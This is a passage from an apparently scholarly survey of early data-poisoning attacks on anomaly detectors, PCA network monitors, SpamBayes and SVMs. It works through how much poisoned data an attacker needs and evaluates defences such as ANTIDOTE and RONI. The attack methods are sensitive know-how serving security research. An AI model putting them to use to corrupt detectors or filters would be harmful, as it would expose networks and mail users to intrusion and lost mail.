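Suppose the intrusion lies D radii beyond the surface of the sphere, so that the mean has to move by D·R before the detector accepts it. The attacker's best choice is a point on the surface, exactly in line with the intrusion. A point further in would move the mean less, and the detector would reject a point further out. Adding one such point to n existing ones moves the mean by R/(n + 1). The sphere moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further along, which moves the mean by R/(n + 2). After i points the total shift, measured in radii, is

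D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≈ n(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean points, that is about 6,400 points for D = 2 and about 147,000 for D = 5. Barreno and colleagues give the same expression as a lower bound on the attacker's effort, and Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) proves it again in the form D ≤ ln(1 + i/n). The bound is tight. In the D = 2 example it gives 6,389 points, and summing the series term by term gives 6,393.

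The attack needs many points because the detector starts with clean ones. Barreno and colleagues first treat a detector that starts with none, for which the bound on the number of attack points falls to e^(D−1). The attacker's first point moves the sphere by a full radius, the second by half a radius and the third by a third, so four points are enough to move it two radii (D = 2).

These figures also assume that the detector retrains after every point. If it retrains only T times during the attack, the attacker has to decide how many points to add before each retraining. Adding them all at once is a poor plan, because points added early weigh the mean down and make it harder to move later. Barreno and colleagues show that he does best to multiply the total number of points by the same factor each time. With n clean points at the start, the same reasoning gives

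i = n[(T/(T − D))^T − 1]

| Retrainings during the attack | Points needed for n = 1,000 and D = 2 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26,000 |
| 4 | 15,000 |
| 10 | about 8,300 |
| 100 | about 6,500 |
| After every point | about 6,400 |

A single retraining moves the sphere by less than one radius, however many points the attacker adds, so reaching D = 2 takes at least three retrainings. Infrequent retraining therefore gives some protection, but it also makes the detector slower to follow legitimate changes in traffic. A smaller sphere is also harder to move, since each step is a fraction of the radius, but it raises more false alarms.

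### A detector that forgets

The exponential effort required of the attacker is reassuring only if the detector keeps all its data, which Kloft and Laskov considered unrealistic. As the training set grows, each new point has less influence, so the detector gradually loses the ability to adapt that retraining was meant to provide. They analysed detectors with a fixed window of n points, in which every accepted point replaces an old one.

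In the version that is easiest to analyse, which they call "average-out", the detector stores only the mean c and updates it with each new point x to c + (x − c)/n. A point on the surface then always moves the mean by R/n, however many came before it. After i points the shift is D = i/n, so the attacker needs only

i = nD

With a window of 1,000 points, this is 2,000 points instead of 6,400 for D = 2, and 5,000 instead of 147,000 for D = 5. The result is the same on average if the detector discards a random point each time.

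Under a third replacement rule, "nearest-out", the detector discards the stored point closest to the new one. This looks safer, because a point submitted at the edge of the sphere tends to replace another point near the edge, and the mean hardly moves. Kloft and Laskov therefore looked for the most damaging replacement at each step. A new point replaces a stored point if it falls in that point's cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored point. For each stored point, the attacker finds the place in its cell that is inside the sphere and furthest from the stored point in the direction of the intrusion. He then replaces the stored point for which this distance is largest. Each step of this greedy search is a small optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently.

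Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for the progress of this attack, so they simulated it. They drew 100 points from a normal distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, set the radius to keep the expected false-positive rate at or below 0.1%, and ran 500 steps of the attack. The mean moved at a steady rate in every case. In few dimensions it moved about as far as in a detector that discards no points, but in 100 dimensions it moved at close to the rate for average-out. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the cells becoming so large that the attacker can replace a point on one side of the sphere with one much further in the direction of the attack. Network data usually have many dimensions, so nearest-out offers them little protection.

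They then attacked a nearest-out detector with real traffic, using 2,950 normal requests to the web server of a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types, which they generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. The features were strings of three consecutive bytes. To turn a point in this feature space into an actual web request, they joined pieces of existing requests in roughly the right proportions. This made the attacker's progress about half as fast, but the detector still accepted the exploit after he had overwritten no more than 35% of the initial training points.

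The exploits were also very close to normal traffic. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, their typical distance beyond the surface ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, depending on the exploit. At such distances, it makes little difference whether the detector discards old points. For n = 1,000 and D = 0.18, the formulas give 197 attack points for a detector that keeps everything and 180 for one with a window. None of these exploits looked different enough from normal traffic for the exponential bound of 2006 to protect against them.

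### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a busy server most requests come from honest users, and they pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov modelled this for average-out by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν, which makes ν the poison share of the incoming data. If the mean has already moved by D radii, an attack point moves it forward by 1/n and an honest point moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift can never exceed

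D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the sphere by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% can move it by a quarter of a radius. To move it by two radii (D = 2), an attacker needs more than two thirds of all traffic, and with a smaller share he fails no matter how long he continues. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, under which an attacker always succeeds eventually.

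The experimental results closely matched the formula. For an exploit against Microsoft's web server, the required shift was 0.18 radii, and the formula predicted that the attacker would need at least 15.2% of the traffic. The simulated attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Across the 20 exploits, the predicted minimum ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Reaching such a share takes much more traffic on a popular site than on a small one.

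The guarantee limits only the average shift, so chance can carry the mean further. For a window of 1,000 points and a share of 5%, the paper's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of about 0.024 radii around a limit of 0.053, and the closest exploit was 0.058 radii outside the sphere. The guarantee also assumes that honest points always enter the training set. A detector that retrains only on points it accepts would start rejecting honest points on the far side as the sphere moved, which would weaken the pull holding the sphere back. This effect should be small for shifts of a tenth of a radius but not for large ones.

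Those rejections appear as false alarms, so they are also a warning sign. Kloft and Laskov suggested controlling the false-alarm rate as a practical defence. A later journal version of their work, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, adds bounds for a detector whose false-positive rate stays limited.

### Turning the principal components of a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, attacked a more sophisticated detector, designed by Lakhina and colleagues, that monitors an internet provider's whole backbone network for denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a victim with traffic, but on a single backbone link the flood can be hard to see among the traffic of many other users. The detector therefore analyzes all links together. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall in regular patterns, and the detector flags measurements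 that break them.

The detector finds the patterns by principal component analysis (PCA). Each measurement is a vector with one number per link. PCA finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. In Abilene, a research network in the United States, the first four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treats the space they span as normal. It splits each new measurement into a part within that space and a residual, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

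An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra traffic, or chaff, along it while the detector is collecting training data. This increases the variance in the direction of the planned attack, and the components turn towards it. For example, a detector might have a single component, with ordinary traffic that varies along a direction u and hardly at all along the attack direction a, which is at right angles to u. The component is then u, and a flood along a is entirely in the residual. If the attacker adds chaff along a that rises and falls in step with the variation along u, but twice as strongly, the component turns to u + 2a. The residual of a flood along a shrinks to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its former length, so the attacker can send about 2.2 times as much traffic without causing an alarm at the same threshold. Chaff with random timing would turn the component in this example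 only if it varied more than the ordinary traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers with different amounts of information. The uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The locally informed attacker sees the traffic on the link where his chaff enters the network. He adds chaff only when this traffic exceeds a set level, usually its mean, and adds more when the excess is larger. The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody has such powers in practice, but this case gives an upper limit on the damage the method can do.

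For this last attacker, they wrote the attack as an optimization problem. Let Y be the training data, C the chaff and δ the size of the planned flood. The attacker chooses C to make δ as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

- the detector's mean, components and threshold are the result of PCA on Y + C;
- the detector accepts a future measurement that contains a flood of size δ;
- no entry of C is negative, and their total is at most θ.

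This problem was too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers simplified it with an assumption about how the traffic varies, which they acknowledged does not hold in practice, and solved that version numerically. In the solution, the attacker sends all the chaff along the route of the planned flood, even though it could have used any other route. The locally informed attacker also sends all its chaff along the flood's route, but has less information.

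The tests used data from Abilene, with 144 routes between 12 sites and a measurement every five minutes. The detector trained on one week of poisoned data and then faced a simulated flood on every route at every time in the following week. The two weeks were chosen because the unpoisoned detector performed especially well on them, missing only 3.67% of floods. When the chaff raised the mean traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods if the attacker was locally informed and 38% if the attacker was globally informed. With 30% chaff, the globally informed attacker escaped detection more than 90% of the time, though so much extra traffic would probably attract attention. The 10% and 30% figures measure added traffic, not the share of training data that was poisoned, because the attacker adds to many measurements and does not replace any.

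Changing the threshold does not repair the detector. Rubinstein and colleagues varied it over its whole range and compared the share of floods detected with the share of false alarms. With locally informed chaff at 20%, the detector's average performance was close to that of random guessing.

### The boiling frog

The detector retrains every week and excludes any measurement it has flagged, so a sudden burst of chaff may never enter the training set. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore designed a slower attack, called Boiling Frog after the folk tale of a frog that stays in the pot because the water heats up gradually. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, so that a detector trained on the previous week's data accepts the new amount.

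When the chaff raised traffic on the attacked links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The detector rejected about 5% of the chaff when the growth was 5% a week or less. At 15% a week it rejected much more at first, but after a month the chaff had changed the detector enough that the rejection rate fell to about 5% as well.

The evidence for this attack is weaker than for the one-week version because it comes from simulated traffic whose pattern stays the same from week to week. The real data changed so much over six months that the PCA detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. The attack's clearer advantage is that it avoids a sudden jump in traffic. It is harder to judge how much less chaff it needs, since the one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to reach a miss rate of 50%, and three weeks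 of growth at 5% compound to about 16%.

### ANTIDOTE, a more robust detector

An attacker can easily distort PCA because it measures variation by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate without limit. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.6. Replacing the 5 with 500 raises it to about 220. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, is 1 in both cases. An attacker has to corrupt about half the values to make it arbitrarily large.

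Rubinstein and colleagues built their replacement, ANTIDOTE, on this measure. It uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to search for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest. No efficient exact method is known, so PCA-GRID approximates them. It starts from one direction, tries a grid of angles between that direction and each axis, keeps the best, and repeats with a narrower range of angles. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a form of median instead of the mean.

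The original formula for the alarm threshold also needed changing because it assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, and the measured residuals included far more large values than a normal distribution predicts. For PCA-GRID, the old threshold was much too low and would have caused many false alarms. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its parameters from medians so that chaff has little influence on them.

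Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE and the PCA detector performed about equally well. Nelson reports that with 10% locally informed chaff, PCA's tradeoff between detections and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's worsened only slightly. ANTIDOTE's advantage held on nearly all routes. Nelson also found that in 24 weeks of data, floods between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left small residuals under PCA, so an attacker could have hidden traffic there without poisoning the detector first. PCA-GRID removed this weakness, although one route at Washington remained moderately exposed under both methods.

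The tests used the same three kinds of chaff, which Rubinstein and colleagues had designed to inflate the variance, a quantity ANTIDOTE does not measure. An attacker who knew this could spread moderate chaff over more than half of the week's measurements, and the median is not guaranteed to resist that much contamination. ANTIDOTE therefore resisted the known attacks on PCA, but it was not tested against an attack designed for it.

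### How these attacks fit the usual history

Of the attacks in this period, only the random and locally informed chaff were heuristics in the strict sense, although the survey by Cinà and colleagues describes poisoning attacks before 2012 as heuristic. The attack on the sphere solves a stated problem and comes with a proof that no other choice of points does better. Kloft and Laskov proved the same for the attack on average-out, even when honest users supply part of the data. Their attack on nearest-out is optimal for each step, though not necessarily overall.

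Rubinstein and colleagues wrote down a bilevel poisoning problem in 2009, though not under that name, whereas the survey dates this structure to 2012. PCA is itself an optimization, since it searches for the directions of greatest variance, and it appears as a condition inside the attacker's problem. The survey's date can still be correct for indiscriminate poisoning, because the 2009 attacker had the narrower goal of hiding a flood on one chosen route.

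The more serious problem with counting these papers as early indiscriminate poisoning is that the attacker in all of them wants the detector to let a later intrusion pass, which is an integrity violation. Chaff made the PCA detector raise fewer alarms of every kind, so legitimate users would have noticed nothing. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, the 2012 paper that the usual history leads to, nevertheless cites these three studies as the previous work on poisoning and describes that work as limited to "simple anomaly detection methods". This leaves out the attacks on Polygraph.

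The sphere is a partial exception. If an attacker moves it by two radii, the old and new spheres touch at a single point, and the detector rejects almost everything it used to accept. The formula for dragging the sphere to a distant intrusion therefore also gives the amount of data needed to make the detector useless. For a window of 1,000 points, the attacker needs about 2,000 points if he supplies all the new data. If he does not, he needs to supply more than two thirds of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov did not try this. Their exploits needed a shift of less than a fifth of a radius, which would leave most normal traffic inside the sphere.

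## The 2008 dictionary attack on a spam filter

In April 2008 nine researchers at Berkeley, some of whom had also worked on the anomaly detectors, published an attack that makes a spam filter reject so much legitimate mail that its users may switch it off. Most of the attackers described so far wanted the opposite, for a detector to overlook a later intrusion. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) targeted SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends only e-mail that the victim will correctly label as spam.

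### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes learns by counting. It breaks each training message into tokens, mostly words and details from the header, and records how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones ("ham") contain each token. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the word w. The raw score of w is

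P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / [N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w)]

The score of a word w equals the share of spam that contains w, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains w. A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, one that occurs only in ham scores 0, and one that is equally common in both scores 0.5.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare words, so SpamBayes smooths them:

f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

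N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the score assumed for an unknown word, and s is the weight given to that assumed score. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word seen in one spam message and no ham scores 0.75, and a word seen in 100 spam messages and no ham scores 0.995.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes the tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, at most 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n remaining scores by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

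S = χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

H = χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

message score = (1 + S − H) / 2

χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which rises from 0 to 1. Words with scores near 1 push S towards 1, and words with scores near 0 do the same for H. (Nelson and colleagues define the two letters differently, but their message score is the same.) By default, SpamBayes marks a message as ham if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

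SpamBayes' developers included the middle category deliberately. According to *Background Reading*, their account of the program, an earlier formula gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including those it misclassified. When there is strong evidence on both sides, the chi-squared formula "reliably returns a score near 0.50", as the developer Tim Peters wrote in *How low can you go?* (2003), a message to the project's mailing list.

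### How a dictionary turns ordinary words into evidence of spam

In a dictionary attack, each attack message contains a huge list of ordinary words. When the victim trains the filter on these messages as spam, every word in the list appears more common in spam than before. Later ham that contains the same words gets a higher spam score.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 50 ham and 5 spam messages. Its raw score is 5/55, or 0.09. After 100 attack messages, 105 of 5,100 spam messages contain it, and the score is

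(5,000 × 105) / (5,000 × 105 + 5,100 × 50) = 0.67

If a message contains ten such words and no other evidence, its score rises from nearly zero to 0.84. SpamBayes would then mark it as unsure instead of delivering it as ham.

The effect depends greatly on how common the word is. All the words in this table are ten times as common in ham as in spam, so they start with the same score:

| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after 100 attack messages |
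|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The attack adds about two percentage points to the share of spam that contains each word. That hardly matters for a word found in half of all ham, but it turns a word found in only 0.2% of ham from evidence of ham into evidence of spam. Personal spam filters were supposed to rely on these rarer words. Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay made such filters popular, argued that spammers could not guess which words were typical of a particular person's mail. Using a whole dictionary makes much of that guessing unnecessary, although it will lack the names of the person's friends.

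Nelson and colleagues' main premise, which they call the contamination assumption, is that the attacker can get some messages into the training set. They assume that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its header, and that the victim always trains on the attack messages as spam. They imagine an organisation that pools its users' mail and retrains the filter about once a week. If it trains on all incoming mail, the attack messages get in automatically. They also get in if someone labels the mail by hand, because they are spam. If the organisation trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. SpamBayes may make this easy, since a message with thousands of words typical of ham and thousands typical of spam would probably come out as unsure, and the user would then have to label it.

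### Is every word worth including?

Nelson and colleagues also asked which words an attacker should choose. Let a be an attack message, and let p describe what the attacker knows about the victim's next legitimate message m, as a probability for each word. The attacker wants to solve

max over a of E_{m∼p}[I_a(m)]

where I_a(m) is the score of m after the filter has trained on a. Their answer has two steps. First, adding a word to the attack message raises that word's score and leaves the scores of all other words alone. Second, a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. So each further word can only help, and an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word there is. A dictionary of the victim's language is a practical approximation. An attacker who knows what the target message will say can get the same effect on it with only the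 words it contains.

The second step is not strictly true of SpamBayes, because the program ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a message contains two words outside that range, with scores of 0.10 and 0.39, which give the message a score of 0.14. If the attack raises the second word's score to 0.41, SpamBayes ignores that word and the message's score falls to 0.10. The argument holds as long as SpamBayes scores the message on the same set of words before and after the attack. The argument also assumes that the attacker can use any number of words. Nelson and colleagues left the best attack with a limited number of words to future work.

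The 2008 dictionary attack is an indiscriminate attack formulated as an optimization problem, four years before 2012, the date usually given for the first such formulation. The problem is not bilevel, because SpamBayes trains by counting rather than by minimizing a loss. A short argument about words solves it without an algorithm.

### Results on 10,000 messages

For the experiments, Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages, assembled for a 2005 comparison of spam filters and based on the e-mail of the energy company Enron. In the main test, the filter trained on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam. They compared three attacks:

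- the Aspell attack, with all 98,568 words of a spell-checker's English dictionary;
- the Usenet attack, with the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of newsgroup postings;
- a simulated "optimal" attack with every possible word.

The optimal attack soon made the filter mark all ham as spam. The Usenet and Aspell word lists share about 61,000 words, but the Usenet attack did considerably more damage because newsgroup postings contain slang and common misspellings that a dictionary leaves out. When 101 Usenet attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" verdict on ham nearly as bad as a "spam" verdict, but do not state whether the 36% includes both. The attack had little effect on how the filter classified spam.

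The same 101 messages are 2% of the spam. A follow-up chapter, *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009), describes the attacker's access as 1% of the spam training messages, which would be only about 50 messages in this test. The difference matters because SpamBayes separately computes the share of spam and the share of ham that contain a word.

With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training messages, the Usenet attack adds 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set contains, so about 86% of all tokens come from the attacker. Each attack message has as many tokens as roughly 300 ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues disclose this and argue that a victim would notice the number of messages more easily than the number of tokens. That seems doubtful for anyone who opens one of the messages, and they chose not to consider victims who inspect their training data.

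They also tested a targeted version, the focused attack, which tries to make the filter block a particular legitimate message. A company might use it to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. The attacker guesses some of the words in the expected message and sends spam that contains them. With 300 attack messages added to a training set of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the target messages, though that was 12 messages out of only 20.

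### Two defences and what they cost

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter trains on it. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares how many validation messages each classifies correctly. It repeats this five times and rejects the new message if adding it lowers the average number of correct classifications too much.

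Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values therefore caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. The harm is easy to see because the training sets are small. With about ten spam messages in the sample, a single attack message puts every word of the dictionary into one spam message in eleven.

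The result is preliminary. The attacker did not know about RONI, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is not wide. An attacker who split the dictionary across several messages might do no more harm with each than ordinary spam does, but would need more messages. RONI also assumes that the mail it samples is mostly clean. It failed against the focused attack because that attack harms a future message, so the loss may not appear in the validation set. Later researchers developed data sanitization, the removal of suspicious training points, for other learners.

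The second defence leaves the attack messages in the training set and moves the thresholds. It rests on the idea that the attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam might still score higher than ham. The filter trains on half of the data and scores the other half. For any threshold t, the defender computes

g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + ham above t)

The lower threshold is the point where g is 0.05, and the upper is where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90. With these thresholds, the filter never marked ham as spam at any stage of the attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even at a poison share of 1%. Users would have to sort nearly all their spam by hand, which is much of what the attacker wanted. The paper nevertheless concludes that both defences were successful.

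### What practitioners already knew

People who wrote and sold spam filters had been arguing about "Bayesian poisoning" for years, but they used the term for two different attacks, which Graham-Cumming (2006) separated in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*. In a type I attack, a form of evasion, a spammer adds innocent words to a message to get that message delivered. A type II attack changes the filter's word counts so that the filter later rejects legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, noted that opinions on whether poisoning worked matched commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter warned of it, while Paul Graham and a company with a Bayesian product dismissed it.

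Most of the published tests concerned evasion. In one of Graham-Cumming's tests, only 0.04% of spam messages padded with random words got through. He also reports a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek in which random words made the filter more accurate, but words more typical of legitimate email than of spam helped spam get through.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd had documented a type II attack by March 2004, in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They added words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to spam, 100 in the body of each message and two in the subject line. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on a public collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 85% to 67%. For a version of the classifier that discarded uninformative words,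 it fell from 94% to 84%. Given the size of the collection, these figures imply that the share of legitimate mail marked as spam rose from about 3.6% to 9.8% for the first version and from about 1.2% to 3.7% for the second. Both versions caught all the spam after the attack, compared with 99.6% before.

This experiment meets the present definition of indiscriminate poisoning and is two years older than the attacks that the survey by Cinà and colleagues starts with. But it assumes a much stronger attacker than the 2008 paper does. The added words were in every spam message, so about 17% of all messages were poisoned.

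Stern and colleagues thought the attack impractical because all the major spammers would have to take part, and each would have a motive to cheat, since the extra words make a spam message more likely to be caught. They also expected it to take a long time against filters that had already trained on plenty of clean mail. Nelson and colleagues' attack removes the need for cooperation by packing the whole dictionary into a few messages. Spammers would still have a conflict of interest, because one would do the work of the attack and all of them would benefit when the victim gave up on the filter.

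Stern and colleagues favoured trusting a word less if a stranger could easily guess that the recipient uses it. The filter would move the scores of such words towards 0.5 and rely on names and words related to the recipient's interests. This suits an attack that uses 1,000 common words, but against one that uses 90,000, the filter would have to treat most of the language as neutral and would lose much of the evidence in the body of a message.

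A filter's vulnerability also depends on how it counts words. SpamBayes counts a word once per message, but POPFile counted every repetition. In July 2006 Guillion and Graham-Cumming, in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, repeated the word "one" 1,000 times in a spam message. The word was only slightly more typical of ham, but the repetition outweighed everything else, and POPFile let the message through. A user who then corrects the mistake adds 1,000 occurrences of "one" to the spam count. They sent three such messages with the words "thanks", "next" and "end", corrected the filter each time, and reported that POPFile then classified a friendly note containing those words as spam. The probabilities they print for this note are identical to those for an unrelated message earlier in the article, which suggests a copying error, so the reported classification is more trustworthy than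 the probabilities. Training only on mistakes doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker causes the mistake that the user corrects.

Graham-Cumming also tried poisoning in the other direction. He sent a filter large numbers of spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, so that each real spam word appeared in a smaller share of the spam. The filter trained on its own classifications. After 341,700 of these messages, which made up 97% of all the mail in the test, it let through 101 more of 3,417 real spam messages, an increase of three percentage points. Overall, he judged Bayesian poisoning to be "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

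Developers of SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, took type II attacks more seriously. A SpamAssassin talk in September 2004 presented the method of Stern and colleagues as an attack "that does work", as long as users train on the resulting spam. Justin Mason, who worked on SpamAssassin, had co-written the 2004 report. Nelson and colleagues did not cite it, but Mason noticed the resemblance at once. In *interesting paper* (2008), a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, he called the new attack very similar and said he had not seen spammers use the method in the four years since. He thought RONI might be worth adding to the program. A subscriber, Amedee Van Gasse, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when choosing training messages by hand.

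Mason also wondered how large the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one. At an average of five letters per word, a list of 90,000 words is about half a megabyte. If the filter learned from at most 1,000 tokens per message, the attacker would need 9,000 messages to include each word in 100 of them. The extra spam would also weaken the effect. The score of the word in the first example, which rose from 0.09 to 0.67, would rise only to 0.43, and SpamBayes would ignore the word. Nelson and colleagues did not test such a limit, but it seems to take less computation than RONI and does not require a clean sample of mail.

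A newly installed filter is more exposed. The *SpamBayes Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) states that the program classifies most messages correctly after training on about 20 spam and 20 ham messages. If a single dictionary message were then added to the training spam, every word in it would appear in at least one of 21 spam messages, or nearly 5%. That is a larger effect than 100 such messages have on a filter trained on 5,000 messages of each kind.

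### Attempts on real filters

Spammers have tried to corrupt the training data of large mail services, but in the documented cases they wanted more spam delivered. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of user reports from a large webmail provider that let users vote on whether a message was spam. Spammers had taken over many accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on their own messages, so that the provider's filters mislabelled the messages as legitimate and the spammers could keep sending for longer. The researchers' method identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

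Spammers have used the same tactic against Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report massive amounts of spam as legitimate. He counts at least four large attempts to skew the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not report how much spam got through as a result.

These attackers get their messages into the training set as ham. In their 2008 paper, Nelson and colleagues excluded such attacks from their experiments but expected them to be more powerful, and the 2009 chapter includes one that puts spam into the victim's inbox. Attacks of this kind rely on false labels and violate integrity, whereas a dictionary attack uses correct labels and violates availability. They also suit a spammer better, since they mainly benefit the messages that the spammer's own accounts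 vote for.

Bursztein describes a second practice, closer to the focused attack, in which people report legitimate content as abusive to harm a competitor or take revenge. He recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it passes a test on a fixed, curated set of attacks and normal messages. The last two checks could also catch a dictionary attack before the new classifier reached users, because both would reveal the loss of legitimate mail.

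## Label flips and the bilevel formulation of 2012

The spammers who voted "not spam" on their own messages were flipping labels, which means changing the class of a training point but not its features. In 2011 and 2012 researchers began working out how an attacker with a limited number of flips could do the most harm to a support vector machine (SVM). Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, stated the task as a bilevel problem, in which the attacker chooses the flips in the outer problem and the victim trains the SVM in the inner one.

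Attackers can flip labels wherever a system learns from its users' feedback. In their 2015 journal article *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues mention shared spam filters and PDFRate, a website that checked PDF files for malware and could retrain on its visitors' verdicts. Their third example is classifiers for "crowdturfing" sites, which pay people to run spam campaigns. The sites' operators can falsify the data for these classifiers because it comes from the sites themselves.

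### Chosen flips and random flips

Suppose two rules disagree on a fifth of all inputs, and an attacker may flip a tenth of the training labels. The attacker flips half of the labels on the inputs where the rules disagree. The data then support both rules equally, and a learner that picks the wrong one misclassifies 20% of inputs. In general, flipping a share η of the labels can force an error of 2η. If the same number of labels is flipped at random, about nine in ten remain correct everywhere, and with enough data a learner can follow the majority.

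Xiao, Biggio and colleagues cite the bound of 2η for adversarial flips but mistakenly give η/(1 − η) as the bound for random ones. Kearns and Li proved the η/(1 − η) bound for an adversary who rewrites a random selection of the examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares that adversary with one who also chooses which examples to corrupt. The extra choice makes essentially no difference for efficient learners that must work on every distribution, but it can make a very large difference on a single fixed distribution.

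The first attack of this kind on SVMs came from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, which they call a preliminary investigation. Their method is a heuristic. The attacker trains an SVM on the clean data and computes for each point

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ

The attacker then flips the labels of the points with the lowest values. The ratio αᵢ/C is 0 for points well beyond the margin and 1 for points inside it or on the wrong side. The number sᵢ measures how clearly the trained SVM classifies the point correctly, and qᵢ measures the same for an SVM with random coefficients. He scales both so that their largest value is 1, and sets β₁ and β₂ to 0.1.

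A point with αᵢ = 0, sᵢ = 0.8 and qᵢ = 0.5 gets a value of −0.13, so it is among the first to be flipped. A misclassified point with αᵢ = C, sᵢ = −0.2 and qᵢ = 0.5 gets 0.97, so it comes near the end. The SVM barely relies on the first point before the flip, but afterwards the point is likely to become a support vector on the wrong side and pull the boundary towards it. The random SVM coordinates the flips, which would otherwise pull the boundary in different directions. The attacker repeats the procedure with many random SVMs, retrains on each resulting set of flips, and keeps the set that causes the highest test error.

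Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also proposed a defence, a correction to the kernel. An SVM finds its coefficients by minimising

½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

where K is the kernel. If each label is wrong independently with probability μ, the product yᵢyⱼ for two different points is on average (1 − 2μ)² times its true value. For a point paired with itself, the product is always 1. The correction therefore multiplies K(xᵢ, xⱼ) by (1 − 2μ)² for different points and leaves K(xᵢ, xᵢ) alone. With μ = 0.1, the kernel values between different points shrink to 64%.

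Rearranged, the new objective equals the old one with all kernel values multiplied by 0.64, plus 0.18 Σᵢ αᵢ²K(xᵢ, xᵢ). The extra term penalises large coefficients, so the SVM spreads its weight over more points and depends less on any single label. But the derivation assumes that label errors are independent, which an attacker's flips are not.

### Two nested problems

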